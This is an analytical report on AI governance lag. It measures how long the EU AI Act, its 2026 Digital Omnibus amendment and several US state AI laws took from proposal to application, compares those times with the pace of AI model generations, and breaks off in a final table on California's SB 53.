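# How many AI model generations pass while one AI law is made?

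## What is being compared, and how is each side measured?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The best-known language model that spring was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. The Act's main obligations cover AI in sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets access to education or running critical infrastructure. They were to apply from August 2026, but *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, notes that an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027. That is more than six and a half years after the proposal.

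Developers of the most capable models release new ones every few months. How many generations of models go by while legislators make one law is, on its face, a simple division:

number of generations = time the law takes ÷ time between generations

If a law takes five years to make and a new model generation arrives every six months, ten generations pass in that time. Dividing the five years instead by the time a measure of capability takes to double gives the number of doublings, and ten doublings multiply the starting value by about a thousand. The two numbers in the division are hard to establish because each depends on choices that writers on the subject often leave unstated.

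### The stages of a law

Most legislatures take a law through similar stages of formal proposal, negotiation and adoption. In the EU, the Commission, the Union's executive, proposes a law by publishing a draft; in a US state, a member of the legislature introduces a bill. During negotiation under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, each amend the draft and must then agree on a single text, usually in meetings with the Commission known as trilogues. In a US state, the two chambers normally have to pass the same text before it goes to the governor. Adoption is the final vote or signature that makes the text law.

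An adopted law may not bind anyone yet. It first has to enter into force, meaning that it legally exists, which the AI Act did on 1 August 2024. A transition period then gives companies time to prepare and authorities time to hire staff and write guidance. Application is the day a particular obligation starts to bind, and one law can have several such days. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) lists three for the amended AI Act: 2 August 2026 in general, 2 December 2027 for "stand-alone" high-risk systems (those in the sensitive uses that the Act lists), and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. Enforcement, when an authority investigates or fines someone, comes last and has no set date.

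The long lead times at issue are those of statutes, and other kinds of rules can be made faster. Emborg (2023), in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem*, points to delegated acts, which let the Commission change non-essential parts of an EU law without repeating the full procedure, provided that neither Parliament nor Council objects. A government can also issue a directive to its own departments. *Between Niti and Nyaya* contrasts the EU's statute with Canada, where people's recourse against automated decisions rests on a directive that the executive can amend. It finds that administrative protections came quickly but were easy to revoke, while statutory ones came slowly and lasted.

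### Where the clock starts and stops

The measured time to make a law depends heavily on the chosen start and end points, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company puts an AI tutor on sale on 1 January of year 1, and a government proposes a law on AI tutors exactly a year later. Parliament holds its final vote 18 months after the proposal, and the law enters into force a month after the vote. A few outright bans apply six months after entry into force, and the main duties apply two years after it. A regulator imposes the first fine a year after the main duties apply.

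| The clock stops at | Months from the proposal | Months from the product launch |
|---|---|---|
| Final vote (1 July, year 3) | 18 | 30 |
| Entry into force (1 August, year 3) | 19 | 31 |
| First bans apply (1 February, year 4) | 25 | 37 |
| Main duties apply (1 August, year 5) | 43 | 55 |
| First fine (1 August, year 6) | 55 | 67 |

If a new model generation arrives every six months, this law took three generations measured from proposal to final vote, or eleven measured from launch to first fine. Parliament deliberated for only 18 of the 43 months between the proposal and the main duties taking effect. It chose to allow another 24 as a transition period.

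The time it took to make the AI Act depends on which events start and end the count. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, counts about 610 days from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to the Act's entry into force, followed by two years to general application. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 373 days from ChatGPT's launch until the Act was "finalised", but 51 months from the formal proposal until the rules for general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots) became binding. The 373 days end in December 2023, when negotiators reached a political agreement. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also dates the Act's adoption to that month, although the final vote came in May 2024.

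The post separates three moments: T0, when a capability appears; T1, when a government first formally recognises it; and T2, when binding rules take effect. The time from T0 to T1 is the recognition lag, and the time from T1 to T2 is the response lag. With ChatGPT as T0, the recognition lag for the AI Act is *minus* 19 months, because the Commission's proposal came first. Adding the response lag of 51 months gives a total of 32 months. The total alone does not show that more than four years passed between the proposal and the binding rules.

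Starting the count at ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is arguably the better choice for the Act's section on models. The original proposal covered only AI systems with a specific intended purpose, and legislators added the section on models in the wake of ChatGPT, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But the rules on AI in education or policing were not a response to ChatGPT, and starting the count there omits a year and a half of their history.

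Liu uses yet another rule for when a government has responded. Statements and early consultations do not count, but opening a formal regulatory review does, even if nobody's obligations have changed yet. That is a reasonable test of whether a government has started to take the issue seriously, but a poor guide to when a company must behave differently.

Unless stated otherwise, lead time means the time from a law's formal proposal to the day its obligations apply. These end points are useful mainly because both have official dates, whereas starting from a product would require judging which product provoked the law. The drawback is that this measure excludes the years of complaint, study and consultation before a proposal.

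### Frontier models, generations and doublings

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. The term is relative, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. A law needs a firmer criterion, so the AI Act uses training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to the class "with systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The paper adds that the Act's wording leaves unclear what counts as a general-purpose model, and that regulators have probably relied on there being only a few leading companies to watch.

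A fixed threshold covers more and more models as training runs grow, so *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also uses a moving one, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Under this definition of "frontier", its forecast for the coming years is fairly stable, with a median of 14 to 16 models, but the count is still quite uncertain, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

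A "generation" is harder to measure than the making of a law, because it has no agreed definition. It could mean a new whole number in a product's name, any new release, or a jump of a certain size on some test. Developers choose version numbers partly for marketing, and their habits have changed. *The Release Clock*, Segreto's personal newsletter and so a weak source, describes a move from one flagship model a year to a stream of smaller "point" releases. If so, the number of releases can rise without the underlying progress getting any faster.

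One way to avoid relying on model names is to measure what the models can do. A *time horizon* is the length of task that researchers predict an AI agent will complete successfully 50% of the time (or at some other stated rate), where length means how long the task takes a human expert. The *doubling time* is how long the longest measured time horizon takes to double.

Other writers measure the technology's pace differently. Kim uses training compute, which doubles about every six months. Emborg uses the speed at which products spread. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. Compute is an input, and it is a poor guide to capability when developers find ways to get more from the same amount. User numbers don't measure capability, though they may matter more than any benchmark result for a law that protects consumers.

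### The pacing problem

The worry behind all these comparisons is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's argument, which includes many ideas for living with it, such as keeping several technical options open and choosing paths that people can later correct. Speed alone would not have solved Collingridge's problem, because a parliament that legislated instantly would still not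 know enough about the harms.

The *pacing problem* is the narrower claim that law changes more slowly than the technology it governs. The name comes from the "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University, and the project's book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), brought it to a wider readership. In the book, legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that the gap was growing because computing power, DNA sequencing and brain scanning were improving exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts had slowed over recent decades.

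However, one of Marchant's examples is a law that would have gone out of date no matter how quickly the US Congress passed it. The statute set requirements for meeting an ozone standard and required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically, but Congress made no allowance for those updates in the requirements.

Later definitions differ. Liu describes a growing gap between rapid technological change and slower legal adaptation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), which credits a 2007 work by Moses alongside the 2011 book, describes a "structural inability" of legal institutions to keep up. One can try to measure a gap, but dividing one length of time by another cannot show that institutions are unable to keep up.

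Over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, helped produce the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report states that the capabilities of the best AI systems "improve significantly month-to-month", whereas a major law usually needs years of drafting, negotiation and preparation before it works in practice. The technology can therefore change while a policy is still being made. The report's example is a threshold that counts only training compute, which may miss the improvements developers now get by letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

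The statement is plausible, but the report gives no calculation to support it. One could start from the same report's finding that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Task length therefore at least tripled in twelve months, which implies a doubling time of roughly seven and a half months or less. Bengio and colleagues do not calculate this doubling time or compare it with the time it took to make any particular law.

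Writers usually assert that AI outpaces the law but seldom work out by how much. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* looked for a formal method of measuring regulatory lag and found none. It lists the number of improvement cycles between rounds of regulation among the things that depend on such a method.

Kim's calculations rest on assumptions. The model has two S-shaped curves, one for the technology and one for legal coverage, and Kim treats the area between them as a burden on society. Starting the law a year earlier cuts the burden by 64%, while halving a two-year rollout cuts it by 30%. Much of that difference comes from the formula. Kim places the midpoint of the legal curve at the starting delay plus half the rollout, so taking a year off the delay moves the midpoint a year earlier, while taking a year off the rollout moves it six months earlier. Kim accepts that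 the percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not precise predictions.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 684 US federal documents on AI, comes closest to a direct comparison. It reports that some provisions took up to 664 days from proposal to enactment, while fewer than 100 days separated OpenAI's GPT-5 from GPT-5.1. Dividing the first figure by the second, which the survey does not do, gives more than six model releases per law. However, the 664 days are for a research fellowship in hydrology at the National Weather Service, for which AI is one possible topic, and the count ends at enactment. GPT-5.1 was a point release, whereas the previous whole-number step, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, took about 29 months. By that measure, the slowest provision cited in the survey took less than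 one generation.

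## How long did the EU AI Act take from proposal to application?

The AI Act's first obligations applied 1,383 days after the Commission's proposal, a little under four years. The last major group, for high-risk AI built into regulated products, is due to apply 2,660 days after the proposal, or about seven years and three months.

Most of the dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* of its work on AI. The two dates for high-risk AI systems come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The day of the proposal is day 0.

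| Step | Date | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Council agrees its position | 6 December 2022 | 594 |
| Parliament agrees its position | June 2023 | about 780 |
| Negotiators reach a political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 962 |
| Council gives final approval (adoption) | 21 May 2024 | 1,126 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |
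| First prohibitions apply | 2 February 2025 | 1,383 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models apply | 2 August 2025 | 1,564 |
| Most other rules apply; fines for general-purpose model providers become possible | 2 August 2026 | 1,929 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 | 2,416 |
| Duties for embedded high-risk systems apply | 2 August 2028 | 2,660 |

The Act is expected to be fully effective on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Many summaries give 2027, which was correct under the original text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), whose last application date was 2 August 2027. The first recital of the Digital Omnibus also gives that date (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law), but the Omnibus's articles move the duties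 for embedded systems to August 2028. The year 2027 is now correct only for stand-alone systems. Providers and deployers of older high-risk AI systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, 3,390 days after the proposal, to bring them into line.

### Three years of negotiation

Counting from the proposal leaves out the preparation. EU leaders asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems at a summit in October 2020, more than six months before the Commission published its draft.

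After the proposal, the Council and Parliament spent most of the time settling their own positions. The Council took 594 days to agree its position, more than half of the 1,126 days from proposal to adoption. Parliament settled its own about six months later. Only then could the trilogues begin in earnest, and they took roughly another six months, ending with three days of talks in December 2023.

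ChatGPT came out six days before the Council agreed on its position. The later chapter on general-purpose models probably gave Parliament and the Council more to argue about in 2023, but the official dates don't show how many days this added.

Negotiators had largely settled the Act's content by 9 December 2023, but it did not enter into force for another 236 days. Legal editing, translation into the EU's 24 official languages and the formal votes took the first 164 days. Signature, publication and the usual twenty-day wait after publication took the other 72. About a fifth of the time from proposal to entry into force therefore came after the negotiators had made their deal.

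### The planned transition

The Act's first obligations were prohibitions. Eight took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, including bans on social scoring and on the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The Digital Omnibus added a ninth, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

The duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. The Commission could not fine providers for breaching them until August 2026, when the article on those fines began to apply. This part of the Act therefore took 1,564 days from proposal to application, or 1,929 days if we count until the Commission could impose fines.

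High-risk systems were to have the longest transition. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, gives its original length as two or three years. Stand-alone systems had two and embedded ones three. In that time, member states had to set up authorities to supervise the rules, and standards bodies had to finish the technical documents explaining how companies could comply in practice.

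The Digital Omnibus then lengthened both periods. Splitting the totals by cause gives the following:

| Part of the lead time, in days | Stand-alone high-risk systems | Embedded high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and formalities, to entry into force | 1,198 | 1,198 |
| Transition planned in 2024 | 731 | 1,096 |
| Postponement added in 2026 | 487 | 366 |
| Total | 2,416 | 2,660 |

Making the law took up half of the lead time for stand-alone systems and 45% for embedded ones. The postponement accounts for another 20% and 14%, respectively. The rest is the waiting period that legislators chose in 2024.

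### Why the high-risk dates moved

The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as managing risks and using data of suitable quality. Harmonised standards turn these requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the subject, and a provider can use them to demonstrate compliance. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system built to that standard meets the matching legal requirements. A provider may comply without a standard, but it must then work out what the law requires and persuade the authorities that its interpretation is correct.

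CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. In May 2023 the Commission formally asked them to write standards to support the Act by April 2025. Parliament had not yet agreed its position on the Act, so the committee began work on the request while the requirements could still change. The final text appeared in July 2024, about nine months before the deadline.

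The committee missed the deadline. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported in April 2025 that the two standards bodies expected to finish in 2026. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which the committee also missed.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional package of measures" that October. The package cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). Several members of the committee objected that this could undermine consensus, which gives a standard much of its authority. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the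 Commission to ensure that the standards organisations work more transparently. Both complaints suggest that faster drafting would have had drawbacks.

The first standard, EN 18286, arrived in the summer of 2026. It covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its systems in line with the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one part of a broader suite. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 73 days after the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems were originally due to begin, so under the original timetable providers would have started with no harmonised standard. The other standards were still in development in October.

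The Digital Omnibus attributes the delay not only to late standards but also to the slow creation of national authorities and of the arrangements for checking systems before sale. Its recitals do not divide the 487 days among these causes, and nobody could do so with much confidence, because a company needs both a standard to follow and, in some cases, an approved body to assess the result.

### The Digital Omnibus as a second case

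The law that postponed these duties took about a fifth as long as the AI Act, under the same ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission proposed it in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), published on 19 November 2025. The law entered into force 250 days later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have applied.

| Days from proposal to | AI Act | Digital Omnibus |
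|---|---|---|
| Council position | 594 | 114 |
| Parliament position | about 780 | 127 |
| Political agreement | 962 | 169 |
| Council's final approval | 1,126 | 222 |
| Entry into force | 1,198 | 250 |

The Commission had proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards or other compliance tools, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament. The duties would apply to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that the tools were available, and to embedded systems twelve months after. If the tools never came, the duties would still apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

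Parliament and Council dropped the trigger and kept the two backstop dates. Parliament's committees thought a movable date created unacceptable uncertainty, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* (2026) also gives predictability and legal certainty as the reasons for fixed dates. Companies can plan more easily around a date in a statute than around a future Commission decision.

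The fixed dates also ruled out an earlier start. Under the Commission's version, stand-alone duties would have begun before December 2027 if the Commission had confirmed the tools before 2 June 2027, and embedded duties before August 2028 if it had confirmed them before 2 August 2027. How much protection the legislators gave up depends on when the standards are finished. It may be very little, with one standard in legal effect by October 2026.

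The negotiations were quick, but the first round of trilogue talks ended without a compromise (Böcker and Strehlau, *Provisional Agreement on the AI Omnibus*, 2026). According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the talks stalled over how to assess AI inside products already covered by other safety laws. As part of the eventual compromise, negotiators took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028.

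Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. (The Parliamentary Research Service's timeline puts the adoption on 29 May, but the regulation itself cites the two June dates.)

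The Omnibus could move this quickly because it amended an existing law and both institutions wanted the same fixed dates from March onwards. They also had a hard deadline, because the original duties would have started to apply if they had not agreed by 2 August. The Omnibus entered into force three days after publication, compared with twenty for the AI Act.

The Commission also saved time before the proposal. Its call for evidence on the digital package ran for four weeks and closed 36 days before it published the draft. It carried out no separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical. Niestadt notes that some stakeholders disputed this, and that the Commission's own guidelines call for an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options. The Commission had such a choice here, since Parliament and Council later chose a different option.

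The 250-day count also starts late, because the standards bodies had said publicly in April 2025, seven months before the Commission proposed anything, that they were behind schedule. The repair took 467 days counting from Kroet's report of that warning. That is far less time than the AI Act took, but it still left companies unsure of their obligations until the last week.

### Arguments for and against the delay

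The practical case for postponement is that companies could not sensibly prepare for rules whose details did not exist. In October 2025, EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), which presents the position of AI start-ups and smaller firms, argued that even standards published in the first half of 2026 would leave providers only a couple of months to act on them. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) made a similar point about guidance and national authorities, and complained that the Commission had combined a necessary postponement with modest changes to the substance of the Act. The dates support these groups on the standards, since the first one came more than two months after the original start date.

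Cost was another argument. When the May deal was struck, Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council presidency, welcomed lower recurring administrative costs for companies, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *EU Countries, Lawmakers Clinch Provisional Deal on Watered-Down AI Rules* (2026). The Commission had estimated that its proposals for the AI Act would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. The new high-risk timeline accounted for between €68 million and €204 million of this, which is less than half. More than half came from the plan to drop companies' obligation to ensure that their staff understand AI, but the final law kept a softened version of that obligation. The figures are therefore a weak argument for the delay itself, and a company that spends the money in 2028 has mostly postponed the cost.

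Opponents of the delay pointed to the people the duties are meant to protect. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. The European consumer organisation BEUC also objected to the delay, and other non-governmental groups had disputed the need for one when the Commission consulted them. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) said the Omnibus as a whole weakened human rights protections in favour of companies, amid pressure from technology firms and foreign diplomats.

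The evidence on company influence is mixed. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the law adopted those dates. But the Commission had already proposed them as the latest possible dates, so the association's request does not explain where they came from. CCIA Europe also wanted providers of existing systems to have a year to start marking AI-generated content. The Commission had proposed six months, and the final law gave them four, until 2 December 2026.

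The delay can leave people unprotected even after the new deadlines, because the high-risk duties do not reach a system that was on the market before they apply, unless its design later changes significantly. If a provider lawfully sells a single copy of a stand-alone system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model after the deadline with no additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have a 2030 deadline. The postponement therefore gives providers another 16 months (or 12 for embedded systems) to place exempt systems on the market. AI products change often, so many of these systems may lose the exemption at their next major redesign, but it could last for years for a product that its maker seldom updates.

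*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. It holds that the Omnibus gave companies more time but made changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the requirements themselves needed fixing, and companies will face much the same burden in 2027 as they would have in 2026. In the Commission's consultation, smaller companies had ranked more support tools and guidance above legal changes.

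Whether the delay was justified depends largely on what the duties would have achieved in August 2026 without standards or fully working authorities. If companies would have made a reasonable attempt to comply, people lost 16 months of real, if uneven, protection. If most companies would have waited for guidance while few authorities could act, people lost much less. The late standards make the second possibility more likely, but they give little reason to think every duty had to be delayed. For instance, a ban on selling a system without documented risk management needs less technical detail than a test of accuracy.

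The EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, an opinion by the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and civil society groups, recommended tying the deadlines to the availability of standards and the capacity of the bodies that assess systems. The final law instead directs the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time". If they are late again, the duties will apply without them unless the legislators pass another amendment.

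### Was the AI Act slow by EU standards?

In the parliamentary term from 2019 to 2024, laws under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure took 17 months on average when Parliament and Council concluded them at first reading, without a second formal round of amendments, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). The average was 18 months in the previous term. Laws that went to a second reading took an average of 39 months in both terms.

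The AI Act took about 37 months to reach final approval. Parliament and Council concluded it at first reading, but it took more than twice the average for laws concluded at that stage and close to the average for laws that needed a second reading. The Digital Omnibus took a little over seven months, less than half the first-reading average.

However, the 17-month average includes many files far simpler than the AI Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that 118 of the 415 files in that term needed no trilogue, up from 28 of 401 in the previous term. It attributes the rise to more frequent use of the urgent procedure and to codifications, which gather existing law into one text without changing its substance. A new law that covers most of the economy would normally take longer than such files.

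The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is a better comparison because it also set new rules for companies and public bodies across almost every sector. The Commission proposed it on 25 January 2012, Parliament and Council signed it on 27 April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018. It took 1,554 days from proposal to signature. The AI Act, which the two institutions signed on 13 June 2024, took 1,149 days, over a year less, even though legislators added a chapter to the proposal.

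On the original timetable, the AI Act would have kept its lead over the GDPR. The GDPR applied 2,312 days after its proposal, while the Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk AI were due to apply after 1,929 days, 383 days sooner. With the postponement, those duties will take 104 days longer to apply than the GDPR did, and the duties for embedded systems will take 348 days longer.

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act, unlike the GDPR and the EU's other digital laws, borrows from product safety rules, under which companies use harmonised standards to help prove conformity. The GDPR also had a two-year transition, and companies complained that it was vague, but it could take effect without a committee finishing a set of technical documents. In 2024, the AI Act's legislators set a date for the high-risk duties to apply and relied on standards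 bodies, whose pace they did not control, to have the standards ready by then.

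## How long do US state AI laws take, and how do other lawmakers compare?

US states have passed AI laws much faster than the EU did. The state laws timed below took between 13 and 289 days from introduction to the governor's signature, compared with 1,149 days from proposal to signature for the AI Act. They were due to apply between 245 and 667 days after introduction. These laws are all narrower than the AI Act, which explains part of the difference. Much of the rest is because a state legislature has only a few months a year to pass laws.

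### Session deadlines

The Texas legislature meets in regular session for 140 days every two years, and Colorado's meets for 120 days every year. A bill that has not passed by the last day dies, and its sponsor must introduce a new one. In Texas that can mean waiting 19 months, unless the governor calls a special session. California and New York have two-year sessions, so a bill that stalls in the first year can usually continue in the second. Each year still has a closing date that most sponsors try to meet.

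Of the laws in the table, SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act deal with the most capable models and the catastrophes they might cause. The Colorado laws cover AI used in decisions about people's jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. Texas's HB 149 covers several areas but mainly bans a short list of uses, such as building an AI system intended to encourage self-harm.

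| Bill | Introduced | Final vote | Governor's decision | Obligations apply | Days from introduction to decision | Days from introduction to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | August 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never | 235 | None |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | 10 April 2024 | 8 May 2024 | Signed 17 May 2024 | Planned for 1 February 2026, postponed to 30 June 2026, repealed before then | 37 | 662 as first planned |
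| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 13 September 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 265 | 359 |
| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 12 June 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025 | Planned for 19 March 2026, postponed to 1 January 2027 | 289 | 667 |
| Texas HB 149 | 14 March 2025 | May 2025 | Signed 22 June 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 100 | 293 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 May 2026 | 12 May 2026 | Signed 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 13 | 245 |

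Most of the final votes came just before a deadline. Colorado legislators passed SB 24-205 on the 120th and last day of their 2024 session, and SB 26-189 on the 119th day of their 2026 session. California legislators passed SB 53 on the last day of their 2025 session. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act six days before they adjourned, and dozens of other bills ran out of time, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* (2025).

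LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows the rush to pass California's SB 53. The Assembly amended the bill on 2 and 5 September, and legislators suspended procedural rules on 5, 9 and 12 September to keep it moving. The Assembly passed it 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day.

The number of days a bill spends in a state legislature therefore depends a lot on when its sponsor introduced it. If Colorado's sponsors had introduced SB 24-205 in January 2024 instead of April, the final vote might well have come on the same day in May. The bill would then have spent three more months in the legislature without passing any later.

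One law can also have several start dates, as the AI Act does. Illinois's SB 315, another law on frontier developers, was signed in July 2026 and takes effect about six months later, at the start of 2027. Its best-known requirement, an annual independent audit of large developers, starts in 2028, about a year and a half after signing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

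### The wait after the vote

Legislators who run out of time can pass a bill they expect to change, if it takes effect late enough. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed SB 24-205 with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it in 2025, before it took effect, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The state had made the law in 37 days and left 625 days for companies to prepare and for legislators to reconsider it.

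Colorado lawmakers could not agree on amendments to the state's AI law in their regular 2025 session, and at a special session that August they agreed only to delay it. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved the start date of the law's duties from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The bill went from introduction to signature in seven days, according to the dates in FastDemocracy's *Concerning measures effective no later than June 30, 2026, to increase transparency* (2025).

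A working group that included lawmakers and staff from the offices of the governor and attorney general then tried to break the deadlock. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law while a lawsuit against it continued. Sponsors introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days later. Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the 2024 law's duties would have applied.

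SB 26-189 formally took 13 days, the shortest time in the table. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* calls it "years in the making", which is a fairer description. Polis had signed the original law 727 days earlier, and lawmakers had been trying to revise it ever since. Sponsors could introduce the bill so late because most of the bargaining was already done.

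Nobody ever had to comply with the 2024 law. SB 26-189 repeals its provisions and re-enacts them with different requirements, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Colorado took 996 days from the first bill to the first binding duty if the two laws count as one project, or 245 if SB 26-189 counts alone. The longer figure better describes the wait for someone in Colorado who wanted the state to regulate these decisions. But treating the two as a single law is a stretch. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) points out that the replacement drops many of the original safety and testing requirements.

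The legislature's page also lists an "effective date" of 14 May 2026 for SB 26-189, the day Polis signed it. In the terms used for the EU, this is the date of entry into force. The duties for developers and deployers apply from 1 January 2027, so using the official effective date as the end point undercounts the time by 232 days. Enforcement may come later still, because until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and a chance to fix the problem if it can be fixed.

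New York's RAISE Act spent most of its time waiting for the governor's signature. Both chambers had passed it by 12 June 2025, 99 days after its introduction in the Assembly, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes waiting until the very end of the year as usual in the state.

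Hochul and the sponsors spent part of those 190 days negotiating. New York's custom for such deals is the chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill as passed and legislative leaders promise to change it in the next session. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's SB 53, according to MultiState. The compromise used much of SB 53's text and kept several provisions of the original bill.

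The promised amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also moved the start date from 19 March 2026, the 90th day after the original act became law, to 1 January 2027, a delay of 288 days. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by Governor* (2026), so the original version was nominally in force for eight days, though it is unlikely that anyone tried to enforce it. The delay probably has a practical purpose too, because the amended law gives the work to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has to collect disclosure statements and fees from large developers.

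California's SB 53 took 265 days to make and applied 94 days after signature, on the state's usual start date of 1 January, so it doesn't fit the pattern of quick passage followed by a long wait. It mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report serious incidents. Large developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, as New York's legislators note in the findings of S. 8828, so they had less to build from scratch than a company facing the AI Act's high-risk rules.

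### Which text starts the clock?

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. For the first six months, the bill's main provisions were protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster. It did not yet require developers to publish anything about the safety of their models.

Those requirements grew out of the failure of SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill. After vetoing that bill, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 was an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. Wiener added the transparency duties on 8 July, and Newsom signed the bill 83 days later.

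There are three plausible places to start counting:

| Starting point | Days to signature | Days to application |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener adds the transparency duties (8 July 2025) | 83 | 177 |
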